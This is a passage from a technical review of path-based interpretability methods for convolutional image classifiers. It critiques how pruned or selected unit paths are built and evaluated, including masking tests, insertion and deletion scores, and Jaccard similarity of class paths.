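For example, suppose a unit $u$ responds to grass and has the value 2, while a unit $v$ responds to ears and has the value 4. In the next layer, $A=0.5v$ is 2 and $B=u-v$ is −2, so $B$ is inactive. The score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(A)+\mathrm{ReLU}(B)=2$, and all of it comes from the ears. If we remove $v$ and $A$, then $B$ rises to 2 and the score is still 2, but now comes from the grass. The sets $\{v,A\}$ and $\{u,B\}$ are equally small and both reproduce the score exactly, so the pruning objective rates them equally. Contribution ranking selects $\{v,A\}$, because $v$ and $A$ each have a contribution of 2 in the original run, while $u$ and $B$ have contributions of zero.

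To show that this can happen in a real classifier, Khakzar and colleagues built a pruner designed to cause it. At each step, it computes every unit's NeuronMCT score and removes the unit with the lowest score above zero. Inactive units score zero, so the pruner skips them and they can still become active later.

One test ran the pruner on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units. About 69% of the kept units had been inactive in the original run. The pruner keeps inactive units because it recomputes its score in a network it has already changed. Computed once on the unaltered network, the same score selects no inactive units, provided the cut-off is above zero.

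The experiment shows that the pruning objective has bad solutions, but not that ordinary methods find them, because this pruner was designed to look for them. The researchers also tested Distillation Guided Routing with gates that started at 1, as in the original method, and about 8% of the units in its top 10% had been inactive.

Khakzar and colleagues support their view of inactive units with a lemma that an inactive unit has a Shapley value of zero if zero represents the unit's absence. This follows almost directly from the choice of zero, because removing a unit that is already zero changes nothing. The lemma shows that the unit passed nothing on, but not that its being off was irrelevant. At $(4,5)$, the worked network predicts the negative class because $h_3$ is off, yet every rule with a zero baseline gives $h_3$ no credit. This example doesn't justify the pruned paths, however, because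 they include inactive units that are on in the pruned network, whether or not their being off mattered in the original one.

Excluding inactive units wouldn't fully fix the objective either. At $(1,4)$, $h_3$ is active. With its gate at 2 and the other two gates closed, the score is $2\times2-1=3$, as in the full network. But $h_3$ now consists only of its bias, so the score would be 3 for any input. The sparsity penalty happens to be lower for the earlier solution, which also keeps $h_1$, because that solution's gates add up to 1.64 instead of 2. An algorithm that counted open gates would select $h_3$ alone.

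Contribution ranking with room for one unit would choose $h_3$ too, but the blank pathway gradient would at least alert the analyst.

### Why the starting gates matter

Wang and colleagues start all gates at 1 without discussing the choice. When Khakzar and colleagues started them at random values between 0 and 1 instead, the paths drifted further from the originally active units.

The example with grass and ears shows how this can happen. If all the gates start at 1 and fall together, the value of $B$ shrinks towards zero but stays negative, so $B$ remains off. The gates of $u$ and $B$ have no effect on the score, so the penalty closes them. As the score falls, the first term of the loss keeps the gates of $v$ and $A$ from closing. The search ends with the units that produced the score in the original run.

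Now suppose the gates start at 0.9 for $u$, 0.2 for $v$, and 0.5 for $A$ and $B$. The value of $B$ is $1.8-0.8=1$, so $B$ is active before the search starts. The score is 0.7 and has to rise to 2. Opening $v$ would raise the score through $A$ but lower it by twice as much through $B$. Gradient descent therefore closes $v$ and opens $u$, and the path ends up on the grass. The loss has no term that would move the search back towards the original activation pattern.

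Starting the gates at 1 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Once the gate values begin to differ, the gates of some units that suppress others may close early, which probably explains the 8%. That figure may not apply exactly to the original method, because Khakzar and colleagues describe one gate per unit, while Wang and colleagues use one per channel. A channel covers many positions in the image, and it can be active at some and inactive at others.

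Two further comparisons favour the original choice of starting the gates at 1. Khakzar and colleagues found that pruning gave paths more similar to NeuronIntGrad's when the gates started at 1 than when they started at random values. They also restricted the network to various paths, each with 2% of the units, and generated images that maximised the response. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based paths produced recognisable figs. The paths from pruning produced something like noise, except when the gates had started at 1. The image comparison is weaker evidence than the unit counts because it depends on judging a few images by eye.

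The 2018 routing paths are therefore probably more meaningful than the argument for them suggests. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if a small set of channels preserves the prediction, those channels must be the ones that matter. The counterexamples refute this, but the paths also depended on the starting gates, which kept the search close to the original run. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is why the earlier study found meaningful paths. The counterexamples matter less for using the gates to detect adversarial images, since detection only requires the gates to differ between normal and altered images.

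Users of such a method can check for this problem by running the unaltered network once and counting how many of the selected units are active. A high count rules out the kind of path that the perverse pruner found, but not a path that works through biases alone. Users can detect that second kind by keeping the gates fixed, changing the image, and checking whether the score changes.

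## How is a path's agreement with the output tested?

Some tests mask hidden units and others remove input pixels. Xie and colleagues masked units, which tests the path itself because it shows what the network does without those units, or with only those units. Lim and colleagues and Khakzar and colleagues mainly removed pixels. This tests the attribution map that comes from the path, while the full network still computes the output, so their scores are only indirect evidence about the units they selected.

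### Masking the path, then masking the rest

Xie and colleagues measure the inconsistency rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes after masking:

$$\frac{|\{x\in X: f(x)\neq f_m(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $f(x)$ is the class the full network predicts, and $f_m(x)$ is the class the masked network predicts. The rate is computed once with every unit on the path masked and once with every unit off the path masked.

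A path is necessary for a prediction if masking its units changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all other units are masked. A good path therefore has a high rate of changed predictions when it is masked and a low rate when everything else is masked.

The table shows the rates for three of their networks, averaged over all the training images. Each image has its own path, made of the most relevant units in each layer, and $\alpha$ is the share of the score that these units must account for.

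| Network | $\alpha$ | Units on the path | Changed by masking the path | Changed by masking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 10.2% | 100% | 12.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.9 | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% |

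In the second row, fewer than a fifth of the units in an average layer were enough to preserve 99.9% of the predictions.

Agreement is weaker in the ImageNet rows. Xie and colleagues describe the effect of masking the units off the path as "very low (0% to 3%)", but in this network it changed about one prediction in eight. Enlarging the path from 41.1% to 65.9% of the units did not improve agreement. One possible reason is that relevance concerns only the score of the predicted class. A unit off the path may lower that score by 1 and another class's score by 3, so masking it would raise the other class's score by more.

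The inconsistency rate also doesn't count changes in probability that leave the predicted class the same. If masking lowers the probability of "fox" from 0.99 to 0.51, the prediction counts as unchanged. A low rate therefore shows that the path preserves the predicted class, but the probabilities may still change a lot. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes the same limitation in a similar score for language models.

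### Why the tests need a random set

Removing any large part of a network can change its prediction. To show that the path is special, an experimenter also has to mask a random set of the same size and find a smaller effect. Xie and colleagues report no such control.

In the worked network at $(1,4)$, masking the path $\{h_1,h_3\}$ lowers $y$ from 3 to −1. This changes the class, so the path passes the necessity test. Masking $\{h_2,h_3\}$ also gives −1, although $h_2$ opposes the positive class. Only masking $\{h_1,h_2\}$ leaves the class unchanged, with $y=1$, so a pair chosen at random passes two times out of three.

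The sufficiency test is more selective here, because the path $\{h_1,h_3\}$ is the only pair that preserves the prediction. Keeping only $\{h_1,h_3\}$ gives $y=4$, while keeping only $\{h_2,h_3\}$ gives 0 and keeping only $\{h_1,h_2\}$ gives −1, neither of which is positive.

In the CIFAR-10 network, size alone cannot explain the contrast between masking the path and masking the rest of the units. At $\alpha=0.9$, the rest make up 82.1% of the units, and masking them changed almost nothing. However, this comparison is biased in the path's favor, because many of the units off the path were probably inactive, and masking an inactive unit has no effect. A fair comparison would mask a random set of active units, with as many in each layer as the path has.

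A rate of 100% is also odd, because it means that masking the path changed more predictions than masking every hidden unit would. With every hidden unit masked, only the output biases would remain, and the network would predict the same class for every image. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about 10% of the predictions would stay the same by chance.

The 100% is probably partly a result of how the algorithm selects units. The path contains only units with positive relevance, so masking it removes much of the support for the class and leaves all the evidence against the class in place. A second control could draw random units only from those with positive relevance, which would test whether the most relevant of these units matter more than the others.

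### Masking one fifth of a path

Xie and colleagues ran one comparison that holds the number of masked units fixed. They ranked the units in each layer of a path by relevance, divided them into five equal groups, and masked one group at a time. The table shows the inconsistency rates.

| Network | Most relevant fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least relevant fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 84.1% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 22.6% |
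| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 73.2% | 27.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% | 6.2% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 7.7% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The rates fall from left to right in every row, which is good evidence that relevance orders the units sensibly. In the first network, a fifth of the path is about 3.6% of the units. Masking even the least relevant fifth changed 22.6% of the predictions, while masking everything off the path changed 0.1%.

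The results for the 12-layer network are harder to interpret. Masking its whole path changed every prediction, but masking the most relevant fifth of the path changed only 9.1% of them. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the units on these paths are important for the prediction. Redundancy seems a better explanation: the network needs the path as a whole, but it can usually lose any one fifth because the other four make up for it.

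They chose $\alpha$ partly based on the inconsistency rate on the training images, and they calculated the reported rates on the same images. They say that test images showed similar trends but don't give the figures. The risk of overfitting is small because they tuned only one number for each network at this stage, but using a separate set of images would have removed that risk.

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues looked for units that matter to a whole class by cutting connections and testing whether the class score changed significantly. They found these critical units on validation images and masked them on separate test images. In four ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on ten classes fell sharply after they masked less than 20% of the critical units. Masking even half of the critical units removed at most 3.8% of a network's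 units on average. Their plot has no curve for randomly chosen units, but the drop in accuracy is harder to attribute to the number of units masked when that number is so small.

### Inserting and deleting pixels

Lim and colleagues evaluate their attribution maps with two tests from *RISE* (2018), called insertion and deletion. Both follow the same procedure:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the attribution map.
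2. For deletion, start with the original image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with a baseline value, a few at a time. For insertion, start with an image made entirely of baseline values and restore the original pixels in the same order.
3. Run the full network after each step and record the probability of the class.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels changed, and measure the area under the curve.

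A good map gives a low deletion score, because removing the important pixels first makes the probability drop early, and a high insertion score, because restoring them first makes it rise early. The baseline is usually a fixed number such as zero, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), but it can be random.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the class starts with a probability of 0.9. If deleting the pixels one by one gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is about 0.28. With a worse ranking, the probabilities might be 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for a score of about 0.61.

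*RISE* presents these as causal metrics. They are causal in a limited sense, because the experimenter changes the pixels and observes the effect. But they measure only the effect of pixels, since the experimenter doesn't run the path on its own or intervene directly on any hidden unit.

The scores also depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. At $(1,4)$ in the worked network, the path's map of $(-1,+4)$ and the full model's "mixed message" of $(-2,0)$ both rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, so their insertion and deletion scores are identical. Both rankings give the better deletion order, because with zero as the baseline, deleting $x_2$ first lowers $y$ from 3 to 1, while deleting $x_1$ first would raise it to 5.

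### How well did the pathwise maps score?

Lim and colleagues compared their maps with those from six other methods. Saliency and Input×Gradient use all the active units. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over images between a baseline and the original, and BlurIG does the same with blurred images. Guided Backprop alters the gradient to suppress negative effects, and Guided Grad-CAM combines Guided Backprop with the broad regions of Grad-CAM. They ran the comparison on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ten ImageNet classes, and on a small five-layer network with CIFAR-10.

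| Map | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-18 insertion | ResNet-18 deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.822 | 0.255 | 0.580 | 0.210 | 0.518 | 0.198 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.883 | 0.215 | 0.689 | 0.180 | 0.742 | **0.142** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 | 0.713 | **0.172** | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.920 | 0.275 | 0.732 | 0.225 | 0.677 | 0.386 |
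| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.928 | 0.438 | 0.762 | 0.246 | 0.683 | 0.396 |
| BlurIG | 0.924 | **0.168** | 0.704 | 0.181 | 0.772 | 0.163 |
| Pathwise | **0.936** | 0.179 | **0.805** | 0.179 | **0.833** | 0.239 |

The pathwise maps have the best insertion score on all three networks, but their deletion score ranks third on VGG-16, second on ResNet-18 and fifth on CIFAR-10.

Recent papers often combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. By that measure, the pathwise maps clearly lead on ResNet-18, with 0.626 against 0.541 for integrated gradients. On VGG-16 they effectively tie with BlurIG, at 0.757 to 0.756. On CIFAR-10 they come fourth.

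Input×Gradient is the most informative comparison because both methods multiply weights by the input and differ only in the units they use. Selecting units raised the insertion score on every network, by 0.053 to 0.116, but its effect on deletion varied. It improved the deletion score on VGG-16, barely changed it on ResNet-18, and made it much worse on CIFAR-10.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion favors maps that spread their high scores widely, because the test starts from a blank image and these maps restore useful secondary information early. In the paper's experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. Lim and colleagues credit the good insertion scores of deep, wide paths to covering the whole image. These paths' lead may therefore partly reflect the shape of their maps.

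### Were the settings chosen on the test images?

Width and depth strongly affect the scores. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, deep paths needed a larger width than shallow ones. On CIFAR-10, increasing width and depth could raise the best insertion score, but deletion got worse when the path reached the low layers. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the objects filling most of each small image.

They do not report which width and depth produced the pathwise row in each table, or whether they chose these settings on separate images. If they tried many settings and reported the best one on the same images, the pathwise maps had an advantage over Saliency and Input×Gradient, which have no width or depth to adjust. They also say that deletion on CIFAR-10 becomes competitive at a different depth, so the score of 0.239 probably comes from a setting that suits insertion.

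The tables have no error bars, which matters most for VGG-16, where the lead in insertion is only 0.008. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports a spread beside each average, mostly around 0.25 for insertion on ImageNet. With that spread across 1,000 images, an average would have a standard error of about 0.008, as large as the lead. This estimate is rough, because scores near 0.93 probably vary less and comparing methods on the same images removes some of the noise. Still, the VGG-16 result alone is weak evidence that the pathwise maps are better. The leads of 0.043 on the other two networks are more convincing, as long as they don't come from choosing the settings after seeing the results.

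### Tests of the pathway gradient

Khakzar and colleagues tested their pathway gradient in three ways. In the simplest, they removed pixels in order, starting with those the map ranked least relevant, and measured how much the output changed. The output should change little if the map is good. This tests whether the remaining pixels are sufficient, and it penalises maps that give low scores to pixels the network needs.

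Removing pixels creates images unlike those the network learned from, and the output may change for that reason. Remove-and-retrain tries to avoid this problem. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels, trains the network again on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, the removed pixels were not essential for the task. Khakzar and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained three networks for each setting. This took 105 training runs, so they had to leave out ImageNet.

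The table gives the area under the curve for both tests, and a lower value is better in each. Birdsnap is a set of photographs of bird species.

| Map | Least relevant first, ImageNet | Least relevant first, Birdsnap | Retrained, CIFAR-10 | Retrained, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.043 | 0.090 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
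| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient (NeuronMCT) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient (NeuronIntGrad) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway gradients ranked the pixels far better than the plain gradient, which uses every active unit, so selecting units helped. But Grad-CAM, which doesn't select a path, did about as well as the pathway gradients.

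As the last row shows, smoothing the map improved every score without changing the path, so the scores evidently depend on the smoothness of the map as well as the quality of the path. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness seems to help Grad-CAM in remove-and-retrain. They also conclude that the results validate the selected pathways, but the tests cannot establish this without a comparison to random sets of active units.

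Retraining also has a drawback, because it produces a different network. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its beak alone, but the feet would identify the species equally well. A correct map highlights the beak. When the experimenter removes the beak from the images and retrains, the new network learns to use the feet, its accuracy stays high, and the correct map gets a bad score. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures which pixels are useful for the task, and these may differ from the pixels the original network used.

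Weight randomisation tests whether a map depends on the trained network. A map that explains the network should change when the weights are randomised. Khakzar and colleagues replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and compared the resulting maps with the originals on 1,000 images. The pathway gradient maps changed a great deal, while the Guided Backprop maps stayed much the same.

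Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a meaningless map could also pass if it used the weights to generate noise. Failing it is serious. Guided Backprop's maps barely depend on what the network learned, yet they scored 0.920 for insertion on VGG-16, well ahead of Input×Gradient at 0.883, which casts doubt on the insertion scores above. Lim and colleagues do not report weight randomisation for their own maps, but these would almost certainly change because their formula multiplies the network's weights.

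### How reliable are the pixel tests?

Later work has mostly confirmed the worry about strange images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares baselines and finds that those that remove information most effectively also move images away from the training data fastest. No current baseline avoids this trade-off. Insertion starts with one of these strange images, so it gives higher scores to maps that make the image resemble the training data in as few steps as possible. Deletion starts with a real image, which is why *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers it, but deletion scores depend much more on the choice of baseline.

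The choice of baseline can affect the score, but Lim and colleagues report one score per test for their pathwise results and do not vary the baseline. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* evaluates its maps with two kinds of pixel replacement to address this. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) instead computes noise for each image to keep the altered picture as natural as possible. Its masks had better total area under the curve than a comparison method whose curves were steeper at the start, so a single score can hide where along the curve a map does well.

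*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that insertion, deletion and remove-and-retrain tests rank methods differently. For example, Guided Grad-CAM has the second-best insertion score on VGG-16 but the worst deletion score. The survey also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperforms leading methods on existing metrics. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports several tests, which is safer than relying on one. It includes tests that remove the most relevant pixels first and tests that remove the least relevant first.

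A more basic problem for paths is that the network may compute its answer differently once pixels are missing. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) calls this pathway rerouting and studies it by optimising a map directly for insertion, then examining the hidden computation behind the score. It points out that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are sufficient along one sequence of altered images.

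In the earlier example with grass ($u=2$) and ears ($v=4$), the score, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5v)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)=2$, came entirely from the ears. Deletion and insertion tests don't detect this. If we delete the ears from the picture, $v$ falls to zero, the second term rises to 2, and the score stays at 2. If we delete the grass instead, the score also stays at 2. It reaches zero only when both are gone, and restoring either one then brings it back to 2. A map that highlights the ears therefore gets the same result on both tests as a map that highlights the grass.

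Masking the true path fails in the same way, because the grass keeps the score up and the path looks unnecessary. If the other units are frozen, the score drops to zero.

### Which scores measure output consistency?

Masking everything off the path comes closest to testing agreement with the output, because it compares the class the selected units support with the class the full network predicts. Masking the path itself tests whether the network depends on it, which is a different property. For example, $\{h_2,h_3\}$ passes this test even though $h_2$ opposes the class. Insertion, deletion, removal of the least relevant pixels and remove-and-retrain only evaluate how pixels are ranked, and weight randomisation only tests whether a map depends on the weights.

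Lim and colleagues mask no units, so their experiments do not measure how often a pathwise path preserves the network's prediction. A simple test would be to keep the path's units for each image, mask the rest in the layers that the path covers, and record the inconsistency rate. The basic control would keep random active units instead. A stricter control would keep the same number of units as the path, drawn at random from those that pass the algorithm's threshold, since all of these already favour the target over the average class.

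## Do inputs of the same class get the same path?

Inputs of the same class get paths that are only partly the same. In every case researchers have measured, two images of one class have more similar paths than two images of different classes, but the amount of overlap depends heavily on how many units the paths contain. Some of the difference between classes comes from the rules used to build the paths, which select units that favour a given class.

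### The common paths of the pathwise method

Lim and colleagues built paths for all the images in their ten-class ImageNet subset and counted how often the algorithm selected each hidden unit. Within a class, it selected some units for nearly every image and others rarely or never. The frequently selected units differed between classes, even between huskies and red foxes, which look alike. They conclude that each class has its own common path.

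The plots cover three classes (bell pepper, husky and red fox) and two layers, numbered 34 and 37. VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so the numbering must also include steps such as ReLU and pooling. Layers 34 and 37 are probably the last two hidden layers. The plots come with no similarity statistic and no matching plot for any other method, so they can't support the claim that the pathwise method is more consistent than methods that use all the units.

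A statistic matters because a class's paths can overlap little even when each unit appears in either nearly all of them or almost none. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, of which 50 appear in 95% of a class's paths and the rest in 1% each. The plot would show a few tall spikes and an almost flat background. But an average path would contain about 48 of the frequent units and 40 of the rare ones, and the rare ones would differ from image to image. The Jaccard similarity of two paths (the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either) would be only about 0.35.

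The difference between classes' paths is also less informative than it looks, at least in the last hidden layer, where a unit's contribution to a class is its value times a fixed weight. A unit passes the threshold only if it contributes more to the target than to the average class, so its weight to the target must exceed its average weight across the classes. For example, a unit with a weight of 0.3 to "husky", −0.1 to "red fox" and 0 to the other eight classes has an average weight of 0.02, so it can appear in a path for "husky" but never in one for "red fox", whatever the picture shows. The common paths of two classes would usually differ in this layer even if every photograph produced the same hidden values.

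The algorithm accepts any class as its target, so one could run it with the target "husky" on photographs of foxes and peppers. If it selected much the same units as it does for photographs of huskies, the path that the husky photographs share would mostly reflect the weights of the "husky" score.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Xie and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images per class and built a path for each from the most relevant units in every layer. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of pairs of paths layer by layer and averaged the results. For their VGG-16 classifier of ten ImageNet classes, with $\alpha=0.7$, the average was 54.9% within a class and 32.2% between classes. Two equally large paths with these similarities would share about 71% and 49% of their units.

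Large paths overlap even if an algorithm picks their units at random. Suppose each of two paths includes every unit with probability $w$, independently of the others. A given unit is in both paths with probability $w^2$ and in at least one with probability $2w-w^2$, so the expected similarity is approximately

$$\frac{w^2}{2w-w^2}=\frac{w}{2-w}.$$

The table compares this baseline with the measured similarities for the ImageNet classifier.

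| $\alpha$ | Units on the path | Chance | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41.1% | 26% | 54.9% | 32.2% |
| 0.8 | 51.9% | 35% | 60.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.9 | 65.9% | 49% | 70.9% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 98% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

Similarity within a class is not enough to show which $\alpha$ gives the most consistent paths, because wider paths also overlap more by chance. As the paths get wider, this similarity rises from 54.9% to 99.9%, but the amount by which it exceeds chance falls from 29 percentage points to about 2. At $\alpha=1$, where the similarity is highest, the paths contain nearly the whole network, and random sets of that size would be almost as similar.

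The baseline is probably too low, because it uses a path's average width, and the width may vary between layers. If half the layers kept 10% of their units and the other half kept 72%, the average width would still be 41%, but the chance similarity would be 31% instead of 26%. The 32.2% similarity between classes may therefore be close to chance. The gap between 54.9% and 32.2% is better evidence, because uneven layers raise both figures.

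The CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 separates the classes more clearly. At $\alpha=0.9$ its paths contain 17.9% of the units, and their similarity is 67.1% within a class and 32.0% between classes. Random sets would have a similarity of about 10%, so paths from different classes overlap about three times as much as chance. This is plausible for a real network, since the lower layers respond to edges and colours that matter for every class. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* keeps all the lower-layer channels in every class's path for this reason.

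One figure for this network breaks the pattern. Xie and colleagues report 86.5% similarity within a class at $\alpha=0.7$, far above the 60.9% at $\alpha=0.8$, even though the paths at $\alpha=0.7$ are narrower. They also report 86.5% for another network at $\alpha=1$, so the figure may be a copying error.

### From single paths to a class path

Xie and colleagues summarise many images by merging the images' paths. They group the training images by predicted class and write each path as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per hidden unit. They then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the lists for each class into $k$ clusters of similar paths. From each cluster, they keep the units that appear in a share of its paths greater than a threshold $\beta$.

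For example, if a cluster contains the paths $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{a,b,d\}$ and $\{a,c,e\}$, unit $a$ has a share of 100%, $b$ and $c$ have 75%, and $d$ and $e$ have 25%. With $\beta=0.6$ the merged path is $\{a,b,c\}$, and with $\beta=0.9$ it is $\{a\}$.

Clustering helps when images of the same class use different units. If half the images use one set of units and the other half use an entirely different set, only 50% of the images use each unit, so a single merged path with $\beta=0.6$ would be empty. With two clusters, each set would become its own path.

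Xie and colleagues tested the merged paths by masking the same units for every image in a cluster. More clusters tend to give wider paths, so it is best to compare settings that keep about the same share of units:

| Network | Clusters per class | $\beta$ | Units on the path | Changed by masking the path | Changed by masking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 78.8% | 29.9% |
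| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 7 | 0.9 | 12.5% | 88.7% | 9.5% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 0.7 | 34.4% | 99.8% | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 4 | 0.9 | 34.3% | 100% | 2.6% |

For the digits, clustering clearly produced better paths of the same size. For ImageNet it made almost no difference.

On ImageNet, masking all units outside the merged path changed only 1.7% of the predictions, whereas masking all units outside each image's own, wider path changed 12.5%. This is surprising because a path that summarises a thousand images shouldn't preserve a prediction better than a path made for that image. One explanation is that a network reduced to the units that favour "goldfish" predicts "goldfish" for almost any image. With one cluster per class, the rate also stayed at 1.7% as the path shrank from 41.5% of the units to 17.7%, which fits a masked network whose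 predictions depend little on the image.

Ruling this out requires keeping only the units of one class path and showing the network images of other classes. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a test of this kind. For each CIFAR-10 class, the method ranks the channels in the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16 by their average activity for the class times their influence on its score. It keeps the top 10%, or 52 of 512 channels per layer, and sets the output biases to zero. The reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and 11.0% of the images of other classes.

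These class paths do respond to the picture, but a reduced network would accept roughly as many wrong images as correct ones. In a test set with 1,000 images of each class, it would accept about 990 wrong images and 986 correct ones. Perfect similarity within a class is automatic, because the method creates a single path for the whole class. The paper describes the paths of different classes as almost exclusive but gives no overlap statistic. They cannot be fully exclusive, since ten separate sets of 52 channels would need 520 channels and a layer has 512.

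### Class paths as unions

Qiu and colleagues merge paths by including every connection that appears in the path of at least one correctly classified training image. This is equivalent to a single cluster per class with $\beta=0$. In LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the class paths had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.5. The path for 1 was the least similar to the others, averaging about 0.35, and the paths for 5 and 8 were the most alike, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues call the differences "path specialization" and attribute them to the shapes of the digits.

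A similarity of 0.5 means that, of the connections in at least one of the two paths, half are in both, so two paths of equal size share two thirds of their connections. This is far above chance. All ten LeNet paths together contain only 13.8% of the network's connections, so random sets the size of these paths would have a similarity of at most 0.07. The classes therefore share much of a small part of the network, and the specialisation occurs within that part.

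The low figure for the digit 1 may have a simpler cause. A 1 usually contains less ink than other digits, so its path may be smaller. If a path is half the size of another, their similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if the larger path contains all of the smaller one.

Unions can also inflate similarity. Suppose each image's path were a random 1% of the network's connections. Two such paths would have a similarity of about 0.5%, but a union of 100 paths would cover 63% of the connections, and two such unions would have a similarity of 46%. The LeNet paths are too small in total for this to have happened, but the size of a class path built from a larger and more varied set of images needs to be checked too.

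For ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of ImageNet classes one after another. The union grew quickly at first and more slowly after about 50 classes. They relate this to ImageNet's roughly 100 basic categories, within which classes have similar paths. However, a union of random sets of connections grows in the same way, because later sets contain fewer new connections. The categories would be a better explanation if growth slowed while classes within one category were merged and sped up again when the next category began.

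### What if a class contains different kinds of image?

A network may recognise the same class in several ways, so inputs of the same class shouldn't always get the same path. Xie and colleagues clustered the paths for handwritten digits and found an average similarity of 0.708 within a cluster, compared with 0.628 within a class. Paths from different clusters of the same digit had a similarity of 0.381, about the same as the 0.391 for paths of different digits. One cluster of 4s contained digits that resembled 9s. Xie and colleagues conclude that the network uses different decision logic for different images of the same class.

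For the ImageNet classifier, clustering did not increase the similarity, which was 0.549 within a class and 0.546 within a cluster. This may be because k-means gives every unit equal weight, so the layers with the most units determine the clusters, while the similarity score gives every layer equal weight.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Every pair of images in a class is either in the same cluster or in different clusters, so the class average has to lie between the averages for those two kinds of pair. But the ImageNet class average of 0.549 is higher than both 0.546 and 0.331, so Xie and colleagues must have used different samples or given small clusters extra weight. For the digits, a class average of 0.628 would require about three quarters of the pairs to be in the same cluster, but four equal clusters would give only one quarter. So most images of a digit may belong to one large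 cluster, with a few unusual ones in the others. In that case, the low similarity between clusters shows that unusual digits have unusual paths, which is less interesting than the network having several common ways of recognising a 4.

Clustering also tends to raise similarity whether or not real groups exist, because k-means groups similar paths together. A useful control would be to shuffle each unit's ones and zeros among the images of a class, then cluster the shuffled paths. The shuffling preserves how often each unit appears but destroys any grouping.

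*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) found clearer groups with a different kind of path. It clusters the full lists of hidden values separately in each layer, rather than selecting units, and an image's path is the sequence of clusters it passes through. In a digit classifier with 30 clusters in the second hidden layer and 15 in the third, four paths covered 97.3% of all zeros, with between 22% and 27% each. The average image for each path showed a different style of writing a zero. All four paths passed through the same cluster in the third layer, so the network treated the styles differently at first and then alike.

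Whether inputs take the same path therefore depends on the layer. A score averaged over all layers could not distinguish four styles that merge near the output from one style with noisy paths throughout. Coverage also depends on the number of clusters, since one cluster per layer would put every image on the same path. But with 450 possible sequences, it is still meaningful that four of them cover 97.3% of the images.

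Different paths within a class can reflect features unrelated to the label. In a network that labels photographs of faces, İrsoy and Alpaydın found two main clusters for "rosy cheeks", whose faces differed in hair colour. Conversely, different classes may correctly share part of a path. In their network for pen strokes, the digits 2, 3 and 7 began in the same cluster because all three start with a similar curve. The 7s left it once the stroke had gone far enough down, and the 2s and 3s separated later.

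Some researchers want every input to have its own path. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues add a module to each layer that selects channels. They train the module so that its selection carries as much information as possible about the input image, which means the method has failed if all images of dogs get the same path.

High similarity within a class is therefore not a good goal in itself. Testing whether similar paths are interchangeable would be more useful. An experimenter could run the network on one image, keeping only the units on another image's path, and check whether it still makes the original prediction. If the clusters reflect different ways of recognising a class, a path from the same cluster should preserve the prediction more often than a path from another cluster of that class. A path from a different class should rarely preserve it.

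### Does the class path depend on the chosen examples?

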